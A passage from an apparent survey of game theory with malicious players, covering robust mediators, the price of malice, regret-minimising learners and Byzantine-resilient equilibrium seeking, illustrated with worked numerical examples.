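Punishment may also hurt the people who carry it out. A negotiator who leaves the table to punish someone gives up any chance of getting 2, so the others may doubt that she would do it. A sequential equilibrium rules out such empty threats by requiring each player's strategy to remain optimal even in situations that should never arise. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* shows that this stricter standard does not raise the threshold when there are coalitions but no arbitrary players. More than 3k players can still replace the mediator without a punishment strategy. If something unexpected happens, a coalition in this equilibrium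 believes that everyone outside it is still being honest with one another, so it believes it cannot stop them from carrying out the plan.

### Turning failed agreement into a profit

Abraham and colleagues prove that a threshold cannot be lower by building games in which players profit from breaking an agreement. One of these games has k = 1, t = 2 and nine players in three groups of three. Each group receives a random bit, 0 or 1. Every player then declares herself either good or bad, and those who declare themselves good also name a bit.

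The agreement succeeds if at least six good players name the same bit, provided they did not all receive the other one. The good players who named that bit then get 1, and everybody else gets 0. If the agreement fails, each bad player gets 16 and each good player gets 0.

With a mediator, the players report their bits and the mediator tells everyone which bit the majority reported. Three deviators cannot stop the other six from naming it, so they gain nothing by being bad. Without a mediator, whatever protocol the players use, one of the three groups can make the agreement fail with probability at least 1/6. Its members then get at least 16/6 on average, or about 2.7, instead of 1. A rational player in that group has good reason to join two arbitrary ones, and the game has no punishment strategy that might deter her, so no cheap-talk profile can be robust.

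In a similar game, any protocol for nine players that finishes in a finite time on average leaves three deviators some chance of breaking the agreement. However small that chance is, a large enough reward makes the attempt worthwhile, so no single protocol can work for every possible reward.

### Messages without deadlines

These thresholds assume that messages travel in rounds and arrive on time. On many real networks a message may take arbitrarily long, so a player who says nothing looks the same as one whose message is late. Delays also create opportunities to cheat. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* points out that in an online second-price auction, a seller who sees a new highest bid can add a fake bid just below it. If all the bids arrived together, the seller would have to guess how high to set the fake bid.

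Secret sharing requires more players when messages can be delayed. With k = 1 and t = 2, the players cannot safely wait for more than n − 3 shares, because three deviators may never send theirs. But the missing shares may instead belong to honest players with slow connections, in which case three of the shares that arrived may be false. The group still needs ten shares, so n must be at least 13. In general, n must be greater than 4(k + t), which is 12 here.

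Abraham and colleagues showed in 2018 that this many players are enough even if an adversary controls the message delays, as long as every message eventually arrives. If the game has a punishment strategy and the players know the payoffs, more than 3k + 4t players are enough, which means at least 12 in the example. If the players accept a small probability of error, more than 3k + 3t are enough, the same threshold as in the exact result without delays.

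A player may wait forever for a message that another player never sends, so she can punish the silent player only if she has left instructions, like a will, for what to do if the conversation never ends. If the rules instead assign her a default action, the threat of punishment works only when that action is itself a punishment.

Geffner and Halpern, in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*, prove that the threshold of 4(k + t) cannot be lowered in general. For n between 3(k + t) and 4(k + t), their proof uses secure computation, in which people calculate a result from their private inputs without learning anything else. Suppose four people want to take a majority vote this way. If the fourth person's messages are delayed, a malicious third person can make the first two report a majority for 1 even though all four inputs are 0. Geffner and Halpern then construct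 a game in which any robust cheap-talk profile would amount to a secure computation, which they have shown is impossible for some functions.

The difficult part of the proof is ensuring that any leak of private information gives someone a reason to deviate. To do this, the game lets players bet on one another's inputs. In a simple version, if the official result lets a player guess the inputs correctly with probability 1/8, a correct guess wins 7 and a wrong one loses 1. The expected payoff is zero, so any additional information makes the bet profitable. For smaller n, the proof relies on the impossibility of agreement instead. An earlier version, *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021), left open whether 3k + 4t is also the lowest possible threshold for games with a punishment strategy.

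### When messages cost something

By definition, cheap talk has no direct effect on payoffs, but real messages use bandwidth. *Regret-freedom isn't free*, by Wong, Levy and colleagues, shows that if each message reduces payoffs even slightly, no (k,t)-robust equilibrium exists when k and t are both at least 1, except trivial equilibria from which nobody benefits. The result applies to systems that are useful only if players communicate and in which a sender cannot prove that she sent a message.

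For the proof, suppose that Ann sometimes sends the first message, to Ben. Ben may be an arbitrary player who never communicates with anybody. If so, Ann would have done better to skip the message, which had a cost and did not change the outcome. Robustness requires her strategy to be optimal whatever Ben does, so the equilibrium is not robust, however many other players there are. Wong and colleagues compare this to insuring a car against theft. Someone who cares only about money cannot make a choice that is best whether or not the car is stolen.

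The simple version of robustness, which tests resilience and immunity separately, fails too. Suppose Ann skips all her messages to Ben but otherwise behaves as if she had sent them. To everyone else, this looks exactly as if she had sent them and Ben had ignored them. Immunity means that Ben cannot hurt Ann by ignoring her messages, so skipping them cannot hurt her either. Skipping them also saves her money, so sending them was not an equilibrium.

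Knowing more about the arbitrary players helps little. If everyone knows who they are but not what they will do, the others must refuse to send them messages. Even that may not be optimal, because an arbitrary player might reward anyone who sends a message by more than the cost of the message. If everyone knows what the arbitrary players will do but not who they are, robustness still fails when those players are expected to crash at the start.

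Wong and colleagues therefore propose that players accept the possibility of regret. In a t-maximin equilibrium, players judge each strategy by the worst result that t arbitrary players could cause, and no coalition can improve on that result. In a Bayes equilibrium, players assign probabilities to different faults and maximise their average payoff.

One example is a repeated game in which players need messages from enough of the others. There are ten players, up to two of them arbitrary. In each round, a player decides whom to write to. Each message sent or received lowers her payoff by 1, and receiving messages from at least five others raises it by 21. Each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. Under the proposed strategy, a player writes to everyone who has never failed to write to her, but stops writing altogether once three different players have failed to do so.

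A player who skips a message saves 1, but in the worst case the two arbitrary players have also skipped their messages to the same person. After missing three messages, that person stops writing to anyone, and cooperation may collapse in the round after that. By the bounds of Wong and colleagues, a player who cooperates gets at least (21 − 18)/(1 − 0.9) = 30 in total, while one who skips a message gets at most 1.9 × (21 − 7) = 26.6 in the worst case. Cooperation is therefore a maximin equilibrium for individual players.

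This equilibrium depends heavily on the estimate of t. If there is a third arbitrary player and all three snub everybody, the other seven stop writing too, even though each of them could still have received six messages, one more than she needed. In a Bayes equilibrium, players who think that two other snubs are unlikely to hit the same person have less to fear from skipping a message, so keeping them cooperating may require a much larger benefit.

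### What remains of robustness

The 2011 survey by Abraham and colleagues has authors from both sides, including Lorenzo Alvisi, who also co-wrote *Regret-freedom isn't free*. The survey accepts the objection and repeats the proof, but it defends (k,t)-robustness as the counterpart of a standard demand in distributed computing, that an algorithm work whatever an adversary does. The alternatives are easier to achieve, but if the arbitrary players do something the model doesn't cover, the rational players' strategy may be "painfully far from a best response". The survey leaves open which concept is right.

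Exact robustness still makes sense when players care only about the outcome and message costs are negligible by comparison. If messages have a small cost, a profile can still be approximately robust. Suppose that sending a message costs c, receiving one is free, and the protocol never requires anyone to send more than M messages. The cost lowers the payoff of a player who follows the protocol by at most cM, whatever the others do. A profile that is robust when messages are free is therefore still robust up to ε = cM. If M is 1,000 and a message costs a hundred-thousandth of what is at stake, ε is 1 per cent of the stakes.

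This argument works only if the number of messages is limited, as it is in the protocol for more than 3k + 3t players. It fails if receiving messages also lowers a player's payoff, because an arbitrary player could then flood the others with messages.

Approximate guarantees have also worked in practice, although with a worst-case model of the arbitrary players rather than full robustness. The survey describes a system for streaming live video between users in which no rational user can gain more than 10 per cent by deviating. It delivers almost uninterrupted video and lets users join and leave. Earlier systems with exact guarantees had a fixed membership and made users send useless data to keep their bandwidth use equal. A gain of 10 per cent may not persuade many people to write or install different software.

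## What do malicious players cost the group as a whole?

Immunity limits the loss of each bystander, but the operator of a network may care more about what an attack costs all its users together. Computer scientists usually measure this with ratios of social cost, the sum of the players' individual costs. The first such ratio comes from Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, and its usual name is now the price of anarchy:

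price of anarchy = cost of the worst Nash equilibrium / lowest possible cost.

Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006), in *When Selfish Meets Evil*, added malicious players, who try to make the social cost as high as possible. For a single game, their second ratio is

price of malice = cost of the worst equilibrium with malicious players / cost of the worst equilibrium without them.

Social cost here includes only the selfish players' costs. Otherwise, as Schmid (2008) explains in *Dynamics and Cooperation*, malicious players could raise it just by increasing their own costs.

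Suppose nine computers are each connected only to a tenth, the hub. Each computer's owner can buy protection for 1. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected computer it can reach, and each owner whose computer is infected loses 2. The cheapest arrangement, which is also an equilibrium, is for only the hub to have protection. The virus then cannot spread, so each of the other nine owners has a one-in-ten chance of losing 2, and the expected total cost is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8.

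In another equilibrium, five of the outer computers are protected, and the hub and the other four are not. Each unprotected owner has an even chance of losing 2, so everybody's expected cost is 1 and the total is 10. No equilibrium can cost more, because anyone can limit her cost to 1 by buying protection. The price of anarchy is therefore 10/2.8, or about 3.6.

Now suppose the hub's owner is malicious and only pretends to have protection. The other nine suspect nothing and stay unprotected, so the virus reaches all of them wherever it starts. Their total cost is 18, and the price of malice is 18/10 = 1.8. This ratio understates the damage, because the arrangement that the malicious owner disrupted had a cost of 2.8, not 10.

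The hub makes this network unusually sensitive. *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs* (DiCicco, Poskanzer and Reichman, 2023) reports that the price of anarchy in such a star can grow in proportion to the number of nodes, n. It also proves that the price of anarchy grows no faster than √(nΔ) if no node has more than Δ neighbours.

### Nine malicious nodes on a grid

Moscibroda and colleagues place the players on a grid, where each has at most four neighbours. Inoculation costs 1 and infection costs L. A player in an unprotected region of k nodes catches the virus if it starts anywhere in that region, so her expected cost is Lk/n. She prefers to inoculate once the region has more than n/L nodes.

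Suppose that L = 100 and the network is a grid of 100 by 100 nodes, with opposite edges connected so that no node is at the border. If every second column inoculates, each remaining column is an unprotected region of 100 nodes, whose members each have a 1 per cent chance of losing 100. They pay 1 on average, the same as the inoculated players, so this is an equilibrium, with a total cost of 10,000. If the players instead cooperated and inoculated the rows and columns around blocks of four by four, the total would be 4,624.

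A malicious node claims to have inoculated but hasn't. If it sits in an inoculated column, it connects the unprotected columns on either side. Nine malicious nodes, one in each of nine successive inoculated columns, join ten unprotected columns into a region of 1,009 nodes. The region's 1,000 selfish players now each have an average cost of 10.09 instead of 1. If nobody suspects anything, the total cost rises to 19,081.

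With b malicious nodes arranged like this, the total is

n + b(b + 1)n/L + b².

The damage grows roughly with the square of b because each additional gap exposes more people and raises the risk for everyone already in the region. Forty-nine malicious nodes, less than half a per cent of the population, can join all fifty unprotected columns, which raises the total to 257,401, almost 26 times what it was.

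Dabrowski (2006), in *A Review of The Price of Malice and the Price of Anarchy*, lists the general bounds of Moscibroda and colleagues. When the s selfish players are unaware of the malicious ones and b is less than L/2 − 1, the price of malice is, up to a constant factor,

1 + b²/L + b³/(sL).

For nine malicious nodes this is 1.81, close to the 1.91 in the example. If there are more malicious nodes than the condition allows, the price of malice is of the order of L.

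### When fear lowers the cost

The result changes if the players know how many malicious nodes there are but not where they are. Moscibroda and colleagues assume that each selfish player then prepares for the placement worst for her. In the example, a player in an unprotected column fears being part of a region of 1,009 nodes, so she would rather inoculate.

One new equilibrium keeps the fully inoculated columns and adds an inoculated player in every tenth row of the other columns, which leaves unprotected runs of nine. Nine malicious nodes can connect at most ten of these runs, making a region of 99 nodes, so the unprotected players are just willing to take the risk. An inoculated player keeps her protection because, if she dropped it, the worst possible region would have at least 100 nodes.

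| Situation | Selfish players who inoculate | Selfish players who don't | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No malicious nodes | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Nine malicious nodes, nobody suspects | 4,991 | 5,000 | 19,081 |
| Nine malicious nodes, everyone fears the worst | 5,491 | 4,500 | 5,977 |
| No malicious nodes, players cooperate in blocks | 3,600 | 6,400 | 4,624 |

Fear helps here because inoculation also protects a player's neighbours, a benefit that selfish players ignore. Five hundred more inoculations shrink each unprotected region from 100 nodes to nine, except for the few that the malicious nodes join together. Moscibroda and colleagues call this effect the fear factor and define it as the inverse of the price of malice. If everyone believed in the malicious nodes but none existed, the total would be 5,905. Schmid (2007) suggests in *On the Impact of Malicious Players in Distributed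 Systems* that designers might use the threat of malicious behaviour to increase cooperation.

The same fear does harm in the ten-computer network. If the owners know that one of them is malicious, the outer nine can no longer rely on the hub's protection, so the arrangement with a total cost of 2.8 breaks down. Without randomising, the lowest total cost in equilibrium is now 5.8. The highest is 9 instead of 10, giving a price of malice of 0.9, but only because the total leaves out the malicious owner. Each of the nine selfish owners still has a cost of 1. Fear therefore helps when selfish players protect themselves too little, but it can destroy an efficient arrangement that depends on trust.

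Moscibroda and colleagues prove that the price of malice for fearful players is at least √π/48, so fear can reduce the cost by a factor of at most 48/√π, or about 27. The grid example shows that malicious players can help. Dabrowski infers this from the bound, but a lower bound below 1 doesn't prove it.

The size of the effect also depends on how pessimistic the players are. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008), in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, object that each player in the virus game behaves as if all the malicious players were attacking her. If she thought the nine malicious nodes were scattered at random among the inoculated players, her expected cost of staying unprotected in the original arrangement would be about 1.4 rather than 10. *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (2008) applies this less extreme approach to traffic by giving each player a probability of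 being malicious.

### Saboteurs on the road

Babaioff and colleagues also study traffic, but in their model a single malicious player controls a small fraction ε of it and tries to maximise the delay of everyone else. If D(ε) is the delay in the worst equilibrium, their price of malice is the limit, as ε approaches zero, of

(D(ε) − D(0)) / (ε × D(0)).

A value of 4 means that turning 1 per cent of the traffic malicious increases the delay by about 4 per cent. Zero means no effect, and a negative value means that malicious traffic reduces the delay. Without malicious traffic, all equilibria of such a game have the same delay, so any of them can serve as the baseline.

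A few saboteurs can do disproportionate harm by taking long routes. Suppose traffic divides equally among five parallel roads, each with one bottleneck, and connecting links let a saboteur drive through all five bottlenecks in one trip. If 1 per cent of the traffic does so, each bottleneck loses 1 per cent of its load but gains 5 per cent, a net increase of 4 per cent. If the delay grows as the fourth power of the load, it rises by 17 per cent. With m roads, the price of malice can reach d(m − 1), where d is the largest percentage by which the delay grows when the load grows by 1 per cent. Babaioff and colleagues leave open how high the price of malice can go in general.

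In another network, sabotage shortens everyone's trip. Drivers start on one road, choose between two middle roads, and finish on a last road. If x is the fraction of all traffic on a road, the first and last roads each take x/2 and a middle road takes x. There are also two bypasses that each take 1, one replacing the first and middle roads and the other replacing the middle and last roads. At first nobody uses a bypass and half the traffic takes each middle road, so the trip takes 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. A route with a bypass would also take 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so nobody has a reason to switch.

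Now suppose that 10 per cent of the traffic is malicious and uses a connecting link to drive along both middle roads in one trip. These roads slow down, so some honest drivers move to the bypasses. Each of these drivers uses only one of the two roads that everyone used to share. The shared roads speed up, and every honest driver's trip takes 1.483. If the delays grow as the d-th power of the load instead, the price of malice in this network is −d/9.

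The saboteurs help only because they respond to where the other drivers are driving now, without foreseeing how those drivers will react. If the saboteurs had driven like everybody else, the delay would have stayed at 1.5. The benefit is therefore unreliable against an attacker who thinks ahead.

Malice can also help the group by deterring selfish behaviour. Babaioff and colleagues describe a three-player prisoner's dilemma with an extra action, "inspect", which hurts the inspector and anyone who defects. A malicious player inspects to hurt the others, and the other two then cooperate if the payoffs are suitable.

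Sometimes no stable pattern of traffic exists. For example, suppose the delay on each of two roads is the square of its load and half the traffic is malicious. The malicious drivers want to crowd the road that most honest drivers use, while the honest drivers want to avoid them. Babaioff and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists if the malicious player can randomise, and that she doesn't need to randomise when delays grow in proportion to the load or more slowly. *The Price of Malice in Linear Congestion Games* (Roth, 2008) doesn't assume equilibrium, only that players have low regret.

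### Designing a network with traitors in it

A designer might choose a network's connections to limit the damage that a few malicious nodes can do by joining regions together. Janus, Skomra and Dziubiński (2018), in *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes*, study a game in which a designer chooses the network, then an attacker who knows which nodes are malicious chooses where to start an infection. As in the virus game, malicious nodes only pretend to have protection.

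Players in this game also care about staying connected. Janus and colleagues allow several ways of valuing a network, including Metcalfe's law, under which a connected group of x nodes is worth x² in total, or x to each member. Splitting the network into small pieces would stop an infection but lose most of that value.

Suppose there are twelve nodes, protection costs 5 per node, one node is malicious and the attacker infects one. The designer, who can also decide which nodes get protection, plans for the worst case. The best design has a core of six protected nodes, all connected to one another, each with one unprotected node attached. If a core node is malicious, only that node and the one attached to it are lost. The ten survivors are worth 100, or 70 after subtracting the cost of protection. With all twelve nodes protected and connected, the net value would be 121 − 60 = 61. With two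 unprotected groups of six, it would be 36.

If every node were trustworthy, protecting a single hub would be enough. The attacker could destroy only one outer node, leaving the designer with a payoff of 121 − 5 = 116. The possibility of one traitor therefore lowers the designer's payoff by 46, even with the best design.

When the nodes decide for themselves, each also assumes the worst about who is malicious. They may protect too little, the opposite of the fear factor, because surviving is worth less to a node that might lose its connections. The designer can prevent this with a good design. With 6,000 nodes, for example, the designer could form a core of 1,000 and attach five outer nodes to each. A protected core node is sure to keep at least its group of six, which is worth 6 to it, so protection is worthwhile at a cost of 5. If a core node is malicious, it destroys six nodes, and the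 remaining network is worth 5,994² − 5,000, which is 0.2 per cent less than the original 6,000².

Janus and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy approaches 1 as the network grows, if the cost of protection and the numbers of malicious nodes and attacks stay fixed. This ratio compares outcomes when nodes choose their own protection with outcomes when protection is centrally controlled. Both cases include malicious nodes, so a ratio of 1 doesn't mean that those nodes are harmless. The theorem also requires that losing a fixed number of nodes make little difference to a large network. It doesn't apply if the network's value doubles with every new node, because losing six nodes would then destroy about 98 per cent of the value. It also doesn't cover networks in which a fixed share of new nodes is malicious.

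A network's designer often cannot dictate who connects to whom. *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack* (2025) considers networks that the players form themselves, with an outside attacker who chooses the target that minimises total welfare. Goyal and colleagues left this case open in 2016.

### Who pays, and compared with what?

A small change in the total cost can hide a large loss for a few players. On the grid, a single malicious node that nobody suspects joins two columns and raises the total by 2 per cent, from 10,000 to 10,201. But the expected cost doubles for the 200 selfish players in those columns and stays the same for everyone else. In the twelve-node design, the worst case leaves ten nodes connected, but the honest node attached to the traitor loses everything. A limit on individual losses, such as (ε,t)-immunity, would capture both losses.

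The price of malice also depends on the baseline used. In its original definition, it is the highest price of anarchy with malicious players across all the games under study, divided by the highest without them. Babaioff and colleagues point out that these two maxima may come from different games. Schmid's thesis avoids this by comparing costs within one game, but the two costs may still belong to different equilibria. Dabrowski also complains that the analysis uses different equilibria for unaware and fearful players without much justification. One bad example can prove that costs can be high, but it need not resemble the arrangement people actually use.

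An operator who knows the current arrangement can calculate the damage to it directly. In the ten-computer network, a malicious hub raises the total cost more than sixfold, from 2.8 to 18, and raises the cost to each of the nine outer owners tenfold.

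## What can be guaranteed when players are still learning?

The price of malice compares equilibria, so it assumes that the honest players have already settled into one. Real commuters try one road, find it slow and try another. They may never reach an equilibrium, since no known method finds one quickly in every game. A weaker assumption is that players learn enough from experience not to repeat the same mistake forever. Some guarantees need only this weaker assumption, and a few of them hold whatever the other players do.

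### Regret

Suppose a game repeats for T rounds (T is now a number, not a group of players). A player's regret is the average amount by which the best single action, used in every round, would have beaten what she actually did:

regret = maxₐ (1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(a, others' actions in round t) − (1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(everyone's actions in round t).

If a commuter's trip averages 40 minutes, and always taking the coast road would have averaged 37, her regret is three minutes a day. Players in a Nash equilibrium have no regret on average, so assuming low regret is weaker than assuming equilibrium.

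A predictable player cannot keep her regret low against a determined opponent. Suppose there are ten roads, and each morning a saboteur knows which one she will take and blocks it. She gets stuck every day, even though at least one road is blocked on no more than a tenth of the days. She therefore has to randomise, like the contestant in Constantinescu and Wattenhofer's four-box puzzle.

### Multiplicative weights

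One standard method, multiplicative weights, starts by giving each of the m available actions a weight of 1. In each round the player picks an action with probability proportional to its weight. She then sees the payoff u, between 0 and 1, that each action would have given her, and multiplies that action's weight by e^(ηu). The number η sets how fast she learns. Suppose she chooses between two roads with η = 0.1. One day on which the first road has payoff 1 and the second has payoff 0 raises the first road's probability from 50 to 52.5 per cent, and ten such days in a row raise it to 73 per cent.

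To see why this works, follow the sum of all the weights, which starts at m. In a round where the player's expected payoff is p, the sum grows by a factor of at most e^(ηp + η²/8). It is also never smaller than the weight of the best action, which ends at e^(ηG) if that action would have earned G in total. So if the player expects to earn P in total,

e^(ηG) ≤ m × e^(ηP + η²T/8), and therefore G − P ≤ (ln m)/η + ηT/8.

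Choosing η = √(8 ln m / T) minimises the right-hand side, reducing it to √(T ln m / 2). The total shortfall grows only as √(T log m), so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Over 10,000 rounds, this average is at most about 0.011 with ten actions and below 0.019 with a thousand.

The proof makes no assumption about where the payoffs come from, so the other players may be honest or malicious, may act together and may react to everything the learner has done. The learner doesn't need to know how many of them are arbitrary, whereas Eliaz's planner and the protocols that replace a mediator both depend on a limit on that number.

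She does need to know what payoffs her other options would have given, and a commuter usually doesn't know this. The textbook chapter *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* describes how to adapt such methods for players who see only the payoff of the action they chose, while keeping regret small.

### Doing well against what happened

Low regret guarantees a player at least her maximin value in the long run. In the four-box puzzle, choosing boxes with the right probabilities guarantees an average of 4.27. A contestant who learns by multiplicative weights doesn't need to work out those probabilities, and she still averages at least 4.21 over 10,000 rounds. If the adversary is careless and always empties the box worth 5, her average approaches 8.

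But regret only compares a player's payoff with what other actions would have earned against the same opponents, who may have left her with no good action. In the workshop, a player who always works has no regret, even if there are two smashers and she gets −9 in every round.

Regret also doesn't account for how the other players would have reacted. Suppose two players repeat the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6 and mutual defection gives each 0.2. One player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's previous move. If the other player always defects, she gets 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each round after that. She has no regret, because cooperating against a defecting opponent would have given her nothing. Yet if she had cooperated from the start, she would have got 0.6 in every round.

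### The price of total anarchy

Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, study how well a group does when its players have low regret. The price of anarchy compares the best possible outcome with the worst equilibrium. Their price of total anarchy replaces the worst equilibrium with the worst average outcome among players with low regret. It is never lower than the price of anarchy, and in several kinds of game the two are equal. In two of these, the guarantee holds even with any number of arbitrary players.

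| Game | Price of anarchy | Price of total anarchy | Proved with arbitrary players? |
|---|---|---|---|
| k sellers competing for customers | 2 − 2/k | 2 − 2/k | Yes |
| "Valid" games, if extra players never lower welfare | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Congestion with linear delays, total delay | 2.5 | 2.5 | No |
| n identical links, load on the busiest link | about log n / log log n | at least about √n | No |

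The last row shows that outcomes can be much worse while players are learning than at equilibrium. Some link may be badly overloaded every day, but because it is a different link each day, every player's average delay is tolerable.

In the game behind the first row, k sellers each choose a spot in Paris for a souvenir stand every day, and each of n tourists buys from the first stand on their route. A fair share is n/k sales. Blum and colleagues prove that a seller with low regret averages nearly n/(2k − 2) sales a day or more, wherever the others put their stands, even if they are only trying to reduce her sales. With 1,200 tourists and six sellers, she is guaranteed nearly 120 sales a day, compared with a fair share of 200.

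On any single day without our seller, her five rivals would share 1,200 tourists, or 240 each on average. If she sets up next to a rival chosen at random, she gets at least half of what that rival would have had, so she can expect at least 120.

Regret, however, compares her with a seller who keeps one spot for the whole period, while the rivals may move every day. So suppose she picks a random past day, copies a random rival's spot from that day, and stays there. If all ten of the rivals' stands from any two days, say Monday and Tuesday, were open at once, they would average 120 sales each. If she replaced one of the ten at random, she would also expect 120. If she replaced a Monday stand, closing the other four Monday stands could only help her, and would leave her in a Monday spot facing Tuesday's rivals. The same holds with the days reversed. So her sales from using Monday's spots on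 Tuesday and Tuesday's spots on Monday average at least 120.

This is true of every pair of days, so a spot drawn from the rivals' whole history earns at least 120 a day on average. The best fixed spot must earn at least that average, and a seller with low regret earns nearly as much as that spot.

The proof requires that the game treat all sellers alike, that total sales stay constant, and that removing a seller never hurt those who remain. Under these conditions, rivals can take a seller's customers but cannot make them disappear. The argument fails for a smasher in the workshop, who destroys value instead of taking it. Blum and colleagues note that in some games arbitrary players can make both welfare and the payoffs of low-regret players arbitrarily bad.

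The second class, valid games, includes internet providers choosing which cities to serve. Each city is worth a fixed amount, which the providers who enter it share equally. In any valid game, an extra player or action must add less to total welfare when more players or actions are already present, each player must receive at least what her presence adds, and the payoffs must not sum to more than total welfare. If the learners alone could reach a welfare of W and some arbitrary players join them, welfare must still average at least about W/2. If it averaged less, the learners could together have earned more than W/2 by switching to their parts in the plan that reaches W. They earned less than that, so at least one of them would have had substantial regret, which contradicts the assumption that learners have little regret.

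That total includes the arbitrary players' payoffs. Suppose one learner can serve only a city worth 10. If nine arbitrary providers also enter it, welfare is still 10, but the learner's payoff falls from 10 to 1. The sellers' guarantee is stronger in this respect because it applies to each learner individually.

These guarantees hold even if play never settles down. Blum and colleagues describe sellers who rotate among several spots forever, without regret, and never reach a Nash equilibrium. In some traffic models, however, play does approach an approximate equilibrium if all drivers keep their regret low, according to the textbook chapter.

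How players adapt also matters. A player who always makes the best reply to the current state may have high regret. In one valid game that Blum and colleagues discuss, when there are many such players, they earn almost nothing on average, although each could have guaranteed herself 1 per round. Balcan, Blum and Mansour find that tiny fluctuations in costs can push such players into far worse states in certain games.

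### Traffic with arbitrary drivers

The figure of 2.5 for congestion games assumes that every driver has low regret. Roth bounds the price of malice in linear congestion games by assuming low regret only for the honest drivers and nothing about the others. The bound therefore holds even if saboteurs foresee how other drivers will react, which the saboteurs in Babaioff and colleagues' model do not.

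A rough bound of this kind takes only a few lines. Suppose the delay on each road is a constant a times the number of drivers on it. Let x be the number of honest drivers on a road, z the number of arbitrary drivers, and y the number of honest drivers who would use it in the cheapest plan for the honest drivers alone. An honest driver who switched to her route in that plan would find at most x + z + 1 drivers on each road. If honest drivers have almost no regret, their total delay C is therefore, on average over the rounds, at most about

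Σ a·y(x + z + 1).

For whole numbers, y(x + 1) is never more than (5/3)y² + (1/3)x². The sum of a·y² is the cost of the cheapest plan, C*, and the sum of a·x² is at most C. So

C ≤ (5/3)C* + (1/3)C + Σ a·yz, which gives C ≤ 2.5C* + 1.5 Σ a·yz.

Without arbitrary drivers, the last term is zero and the bound is the usual 2.5. If the plan spreads 1,000 honest drivers evenly over five identical roads, and ten arbitrary drivers each use all five roads in one trip, then z is a twentieth of y on every road and the bound rises to 2.575.

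This bound limits how long the delays can get, but it gives little indication of how much damage the ten drivers do. If the honest drivers stay evenly spread, their delay rises by only 5 per cent. But the bound would also allow a group that had the lowest possible delay to end up with more than two and a half times as much.

Much tighter limits are possible when someone coordinates the honest traffic. *The Effect of Malice on Social Optimum in Linear Load Balancing Games* (Chakrabarty, Karande and Sangwan, 2009) considers parallel roads with linear delays, where a malicious player controls a fraction α of the traffic. The coordinator can divide the honest traffic in the same proportions as the best plan for all traffic. Whatever the malicious player does, the average honest delay is then at most 1 + α/2 times the average in that plan. If 10 per cent of traffic is malicious, the increase is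 at most 5 per cent.

They also find that if the coordinator responds optimally, the malicious player can do no more harm than the same amount of ordinary selfish traffic. Both results depend on the roads being parallel. If one extra route passes along all of them, the harm can again grow in proportion to the number of roads.

### Learning from neighbours who may lie

Players in a large network often cannot see what everyone else is doing and must work it out from messages. An arbitrary player can then do harm by lying, even if her own actions have little effect. Two algorithms from 2025 are designed to bring honest players to an equilibrium despite this, one by discarding extreme reports and the other by identifying the liars.

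Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) take the first approach in *Decentralized online stochastic generalized Nash Equilibrium seeking for multi-cluster games*. Their players form clusters, each with its own common goal. A cluster might be the subsidiaries of one company, which competes with other companies in the same markets. Costs vary at random, and players learn them only after deciding. Each honest player keeps an estimate of everyone's decisions and updates it from her neighbours' reports. For each number in the estimate, she first discards the b highest and b lowest reported values. If b = 1 and the reports are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 10,000, she drops 10 and 10,000 and averages the rest with her own estimate. If at most b reports are false, any false report she keeps lies between two honest ones.

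The players don't know who the attackers are, but they must know an upper limit b on the number of attackers. Each honest player needs at least 2b + 1 neighbours who send her messages, so if the limit is ten attackers, she needs at least 21. Even after every attacker and any b incoming links of each honest player are removed, information must still be able to spread from some group of honest players to all the others.

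Liu and colleagues state that, under these and other conditions, total regret and total violations of shared limits, such as a market's capacity, grow more slowly than time, so their averages approach zero. But their regret differs from the one defined above because it evaluates each honest player's decision as if everyone else, including the attackers, were at equilibrium. It therefore leaves out the loss when an attacker floods a market with goods and the price collapses.

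The theorem itself also has a problem, because the adjustments it prescribes shrink too quickly. In round t, a player moves by less than 1/t³ times the slope of her cost. Suppose her cost is (x − 10)²/2, whatever the others do, and she starts at x = 0. She does not move in the first round, and all her later moves together take her less than a fifth of the way to 10. Her regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even with no attackers.

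The evidence for the method therefore comes mainly from simulations. In the larger one, 10 of 100 companies sent random noise, huge numbers, reversed signs or magnified copies of honest messages. Both measures still grew more slowly than time, even though one cluster contained six attackers and the algorithm allowed for only three. But these attacks follow fixed rules, and an attacker who knew the filter could choose false values just inside the range it accepts.

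*Fast Distributed Algorithm for Aggregative Games in Malicious Environment* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead has players try to identify the attackers. In an aggregative game, a player's cost depends on her own action and on the total of everyone's actions, as when the price of electricity rises with total demand. Each player repeatedly receives a noisy signal between 0 and 1 about whether each neighbour is trustworthy, for example from the physical characteristics of a wireless transmission. For each neighbour, she subtracts 1/2 from every signal and adds up the results, and she ignores the neighbour whenever the sum is negative.

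If the signals about a neighbour differ from 1/2 by E on average, the probability of misjudging that neighbour after s independent signals is at most e^(−2E²s). With E = 0.1, this bound is about 14 per cent after 100 signals and 0.005 per cent after 500. Whenever players change their minds about a neighbour, they spread the news and restart the calculation, so that earlier lies don't affect the new result.

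This method needs no limit on the share of attackers, but it does need signals that are right on average and honest players who can all reach one another through honest intermediaries. The expected squared distance from equilibrium then approaches zero if the players' adjustments shrink at a suitable rate. Guo and colleagues also conclude that the time needed to identify everyone correctly doesn't depend on the number of players, but their proof considers only one link, and each additional link adds a chance of error. With 1,000 links, the upper bound on the probability that at least one is wrong after 500 signals is 4.5 per cent. More signals reduce this risk, so the players still approach equilibrium, but more slowly.

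The test was again a simulation, with two attackers added to eight hybrid vehicles that choose how much to charge. In one run, a vehicle's belief about an attacker changed five times before settling in round 20. The error, averaged over 2,000 runs, became small.

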